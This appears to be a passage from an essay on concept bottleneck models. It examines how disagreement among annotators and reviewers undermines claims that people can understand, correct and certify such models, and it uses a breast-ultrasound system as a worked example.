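Madsen and colleagues distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is causally faithful if it correctly predicts how changing a concept's value will change the output. It is semantically faithful if the concept's name correctly describes what the value encodes. In Steerling-8B, the score for each possible output word is an exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so anyone can calculate the effect of removing a concept from the sum. But the sum would still be exact if a concept named "sports" also carried hidden information about gender.

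Disagreement about concepts threatens semantic faithfulness. A moderator who sees a score of 0.9 for "harassment" understands the decision only if they would apply the word to the same kinds of text as whoever labelled the training data. To test this, a developer could ask moderators to label texts without seeing the model's scores. If their labels often contradict the scores, the concept's name misleads them, even if the calculation is correct.

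Published tests are usually easier than this. Madsen and colleagues showed nine people the words most typical of texts with a given concept and asked them to name it, for 100 concepts in all. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, that they were borderline in 27%, and that they were incoherent in 17%. Agreement was moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect). In a second test, people rated how well different names fitted the words. The library's names, written by a language model, averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.08 to 2.72 for names borrowed from similar but wrong concepts.

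The library's names therefore summarize the word lists well, but two people can accept "sarcasm" as the name for a list of words and still disagree about whether a particular sentence is sarcastic. Sun and colleagues asked workers whether a concept's name fitted the texts with the highest scores for it, which are also the texts people are least likely to disagree about.

The training labels used by Sun and colleagues can also lead readers to misunderstand the scores. A language model first lists concepts for each class, such as positive and negative film reviews. A program then scores how similar each text is to each concept, and sets the score to zero if the concept came from another class's list. If "excellent acting" is on the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a training label of 0 for that concept. Setting these scores to zero raised accuracy on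 film reviews from 90.1% to 94.1% by putting information about the final label into the concept labels. Someone who sees a low score for "excellent acting" could therefore wrongly conclude that the reviewer did not praise the acting.

Defenders of CBMs can reply that a word doesn't need an exact boundary to be useful, because most cases are not borderline and people can learn how a model uses a word by looking at examples. This is a good reply when people dispute only a small share of cases. It is much weaker for a concept like "high cheekbones", on which the two annotators in the face study agreed no more often than they would by chance.

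Even people who agree about every concept may not fully understand a model's decision if the model also uses other information. In *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026) describe a model that uses unnamed image features as well as concepts. They warn readers not to treat the concepts as a complete causal explanation of the model's decisions.

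### Correcting a decision

A correction works as intended only if the reviewer applies the concept the way it was applied in the labels f learned from. Reviewers must also agree with each other, or the result will depend on who makes the correction. The claim that corrections work as intended fails if two qualified reviewers correcting the same cases often reach different final labels, or if real people's corrections don't make the model more accurate. In the dermatology study described earlier, the doctors' corrections mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses.

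Reviewers can differ surprisingly often even when they agree well on each concept. Suppose two reviewers each check the same ten concepts, agree on each one 90% of the time, and disagree independently from one concept to the next. The probability that they agree on all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

They therefore give f identical values in only about 35% of cases. On average, they disagree about one concept per case.

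Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. In every row of the table, the reviewers agree on 90% of the concepts on average, but the share of cases in which they agree on all ten ranges from 0% to 90%.

| Pattern of disagreement | Cases in which all ten values match |
|---|---|
| Independent, with 90% agreement on every concept | 35% |
| Five pairs of concepts, such as "red belly" and "rufous belly", on which reviewers always disagree together | 59% |
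| 98% agreement per concept on the easiest 80% of cases, and 58% on the rest | 65% |
| All disagreements in the same 10% of cases, on every concept | 90% |
| Complete agreement on eight concepts, and 50% on each of the other two | 25% |
| Exactly one disagreement in every case | 0% |

When reviewers find the same cases difficult, their disagreements are concentrated in fewer cases, so they agree on every concept in more cases. But they agree less on the difficult cases, which most need review. In the third row, they agree on all ten concepts in less than 1% of the difficult cases. When a few concepts cause most of the disagreement, as in the fifth row, average agreement overstates the reviewers' consistency.

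Reviewers may also agree because they both defer to the model. In experiments by Bogani and colleagues, people who could change concept values left most of the wrong ones unchanged. Two such reviewers would often submit identical values without judging the concepts the same way. Developers should therefore measure agreement before reviewers see the model's scores.

Two reviewers who agree about every value can still get different results if they correct different concepts. *TRACE* (2026) tested a CBM that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. When a program corrected more than two randomly chosen concepts, the model was less accurate than with no corrections. Some concepts, such as the percentage change in a tumour's size, are calculated from others, so a partial correction can leave them inconsistent. But accuracy rose sharply when the program corrected the most influential concepts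 first.

The best defence of the claim is that reviewers don't have to agree on every concept if their corrections lead to the same final label. A developer can test this by having two people correct the same cases and comparing the final labels. If the labels match 95% of the time, differences in the concepts rarely affect the decision. They still matter to someone who is owed an explanation, because two reviewers could give that person different reasons for the same decision.

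### Certifying a model by its concept accuracy

Concept accuracy measures how often a model matches a set of test labels. It can show that the model is suitable for oversight only if those labels represent the judgment of the people who will use it. In the experiments by Laguna and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o labeled which of two answers was more honest, more helpful and so on. High concept accuracy therefore means that the reward model can predict GPT-4o's honesty labels. The experiments did not test whether the people who audit the reward model would choose the same labels.

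Disagreement also limits how often a model can match a new annotator's labels. Suppose a share m of annotators give the more common answer for an item. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², while the best possible model matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability m. If two annotators agree 90% of the time and every item is equally disputed, m is about 0.95, so no model can match a new annotator more than about 95% of the time. If annotators are instead evenly split on 20% of items and unanimous on the rest, they still agree 90% of the time, but m averages 0.90 and the limit is 90%. A model can score higher against a majority vote or one person's own labels, but that score doesn't measure how often the next reviewer will agree with it.

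A fair standard is whether the model agrees with new annotators about a concept as often as they agree with each other. If it agrees with them much less often, its accuracy on the original test labels does not justify certifying it. If it does equally well, the developer can reasonably claim that it labels that concept about as consistently as another person would, at least for similar people and images. The model could still be using the wrong evidence, as the audit of CUB found, so it also needs a grounding test.

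### Fixing the definition in writing

An organisation can answer many of these objections by writing its own definitions and training its reviewers to apply them. Radiologists have tried this on a large scale. In 2003, the American College of Radiology published standard terms for describing breast lesions in ultrasound images, as part of its BI-RADS system. After the terms had been in use for ten years, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found that agreement between readers still ranged from fair to substantial, as it had in a 2006 study. Readers' agreement with their own earlier answers was higher, ranging from substantial to almost perfect, which suggests that some of the differences between readers were systematic.

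An organisation can add further checks. In the breast-ultrasound study by Lai and colleagues, for example, two readers followed the same BI-RADS rules and could mark a feature as impossible to assess. A senior reader then settled their disagreements. A hospital could also train its reviewers on the settled cases and test them regularly.

A shared definition would make the hospital's reviewers more consistent. The training labels and later corrections would both follow it, two reviewers would be more likely to get the same result, and the hospital could notice when someone's standards drifted. That may be enough for quality control within the hospital.

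Training annotators to agree would not make outsiders understand the words in the same way. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that bans "offensive language" without stating whether people may quote it for educational purposes. A company could decide that quotations count and train all its moderators to remove them. Its CBM might then detect "offensive language" very consistently. But a teacher whose lesson was removed would think that explanation was false, and the moderators' agreement would be no reason for the teacher to change their mind.

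Publishing the definition with examples would let the teacher see which rule the company had applied and argue against it. The company could then claim that people who have learned its definition can understand the model's decisions, but not that anyone who reads the concept's name will understand them.

This limitation matters less when something other than opinion can settle the final label. Biopsy results can show whether a particular definition of "irregular margin" helps detect cancer, even if patients understand the term differently. There is no such test for offensiveness, and people disagree about the final label as well as the concept.

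### What a claim about oversight should report

A developer who claims that people can oversee a model through its concepts should report six things.

- **Annotators per item.** This includes how many items more than one person labelled.
- **Agreement for each concept.** Averages can hide a concept that people can't label consistently, and agreement on "present" and "absent" should be separate.
- **The aggregation rule, including any cut-offs.** In the LIDC-IDRI lung scans, *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* counts a nodule as having spikes if the radiologists' median rating is at least 3, which hides their disagreement just as averaging does. Ali and colleagues use the same collection but train on soft labels that preserve the differences between readers.
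- **Accuracy against held-out annotators.** These are people whose labels the developer did not use in training. When Ali and colleagues tested their model on a separately annotated collection of scans, its AUC for cancer fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Differences in patients, scanners or annotators could explain this, so a developer also needs new annotators to label the original scans.
- **Intervention results with real people's labels.** At least two people should correct the same cases, so that the developer can report how often they get the same final label.
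- **A grounding test.** The score should change when the relevant evidence is hidden, and stay roughly the same when something else is.

Heat maps, like the saliency maps used on CUB, are a weaker test of grounding. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two radiologists independently agreed that the highlighted areas matched the named concepts. But a heat map can highlight a lesion's margin even if the model applies a different standard for "irregular" than a radiologist would. When the same study set high concept scores to zero, diagnoses became less accurate. This is evidence that the label predictor uses the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores depend on the right image features.

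### The list applied to a breast-ultrasound model

Bunnell and colleagues' system is a useful example because they report more about disagreement than most developers do. One radiologist with eight years' experience labelled 10,291 images, and a second independently read 900 of them. The researchers reduced each of the five BI-RADS features to two options, "typical of a benign lesion" or "suspicious". The table compares how well the radiologists agreed on 620 lesions that both had outlined and how well the model predicted the first radiologist's labels.

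| Feature | Agreement between radiologists (kappa) | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Echo pattern (brightness inside the lesion) | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Shape | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Orientation | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Posterior features (changes in the image behind the lesion) | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The model did worst on the feature that the radiologists agreed about least. Training did not use the second radiologist's labels, so they cannot have caused the poor result. A more likely explanation is that posterior features are hard for both people and models to judge, though five features are too few to establish a pattern.

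Kappa alone does not determine how often the radiologists agreed on all five features of a lesion. If each radiologist had marked half of the lesions as suspicious for any given feature, and their disagreements were independent across features, they would have agreed on all five for about 32% of lesions. If each had marked 20% as suspicious, the figure would be about 50%. The researchers could calculate the real figure from their data.

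| What to report | What the paper reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | One for most images, two for 900 | Nothing |
| Agreement for each concept | Kappa for all five features | Separate agreement on "benign" and "suspicious" |
| Aggregation rule | The first radiologist's labels, reduced to two options | Results with the second radiologist's labels |
| Accuracy against held-out annotators | Accuracy against the first radiologist only | Accuracy against the second radiologist |
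| Interventions with real people's labels | A program inserted the first radiologist's labels | Corrections from anyone else |
| Grounding test | None | A test that hides the evidence for each feature |

The researchers also removed 172 images in which the first radiologist was unsure where a lesion was or how to describe it, so the reported results leave out some of the cases in which reviewers would be most likely to disagree.

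The intervention results only partly support the claim that radiologists can fix errors in real time. The program changed only the concepts the model had got wrong. A mild correction moved the concept's score just past the cut-off, to 0.51, and a strong one moved it to 0.99. In the simplest version of the model, mild corrections raised the AUC for cancer from 0.863 to 0.885, but strong corrections lowered it to 0.839. Strong corrections made every version worse, probably because the label predictor had learned from the model's own less extreme scores. A radiologist who is sure that a margin is irregular would naturally make a strong correction, so the interface would have to soften it before passing it to the model.

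Bunnell and colleagues could fill two of the gaps with the second radiologist's readings of test images, which they already have. They could use these readings to check the model's concept accuracy and as a second set of corrections. Testing grounding would require a new experiment, such as blurring the area behind a lesion to see whether only the score for posterior features changes.
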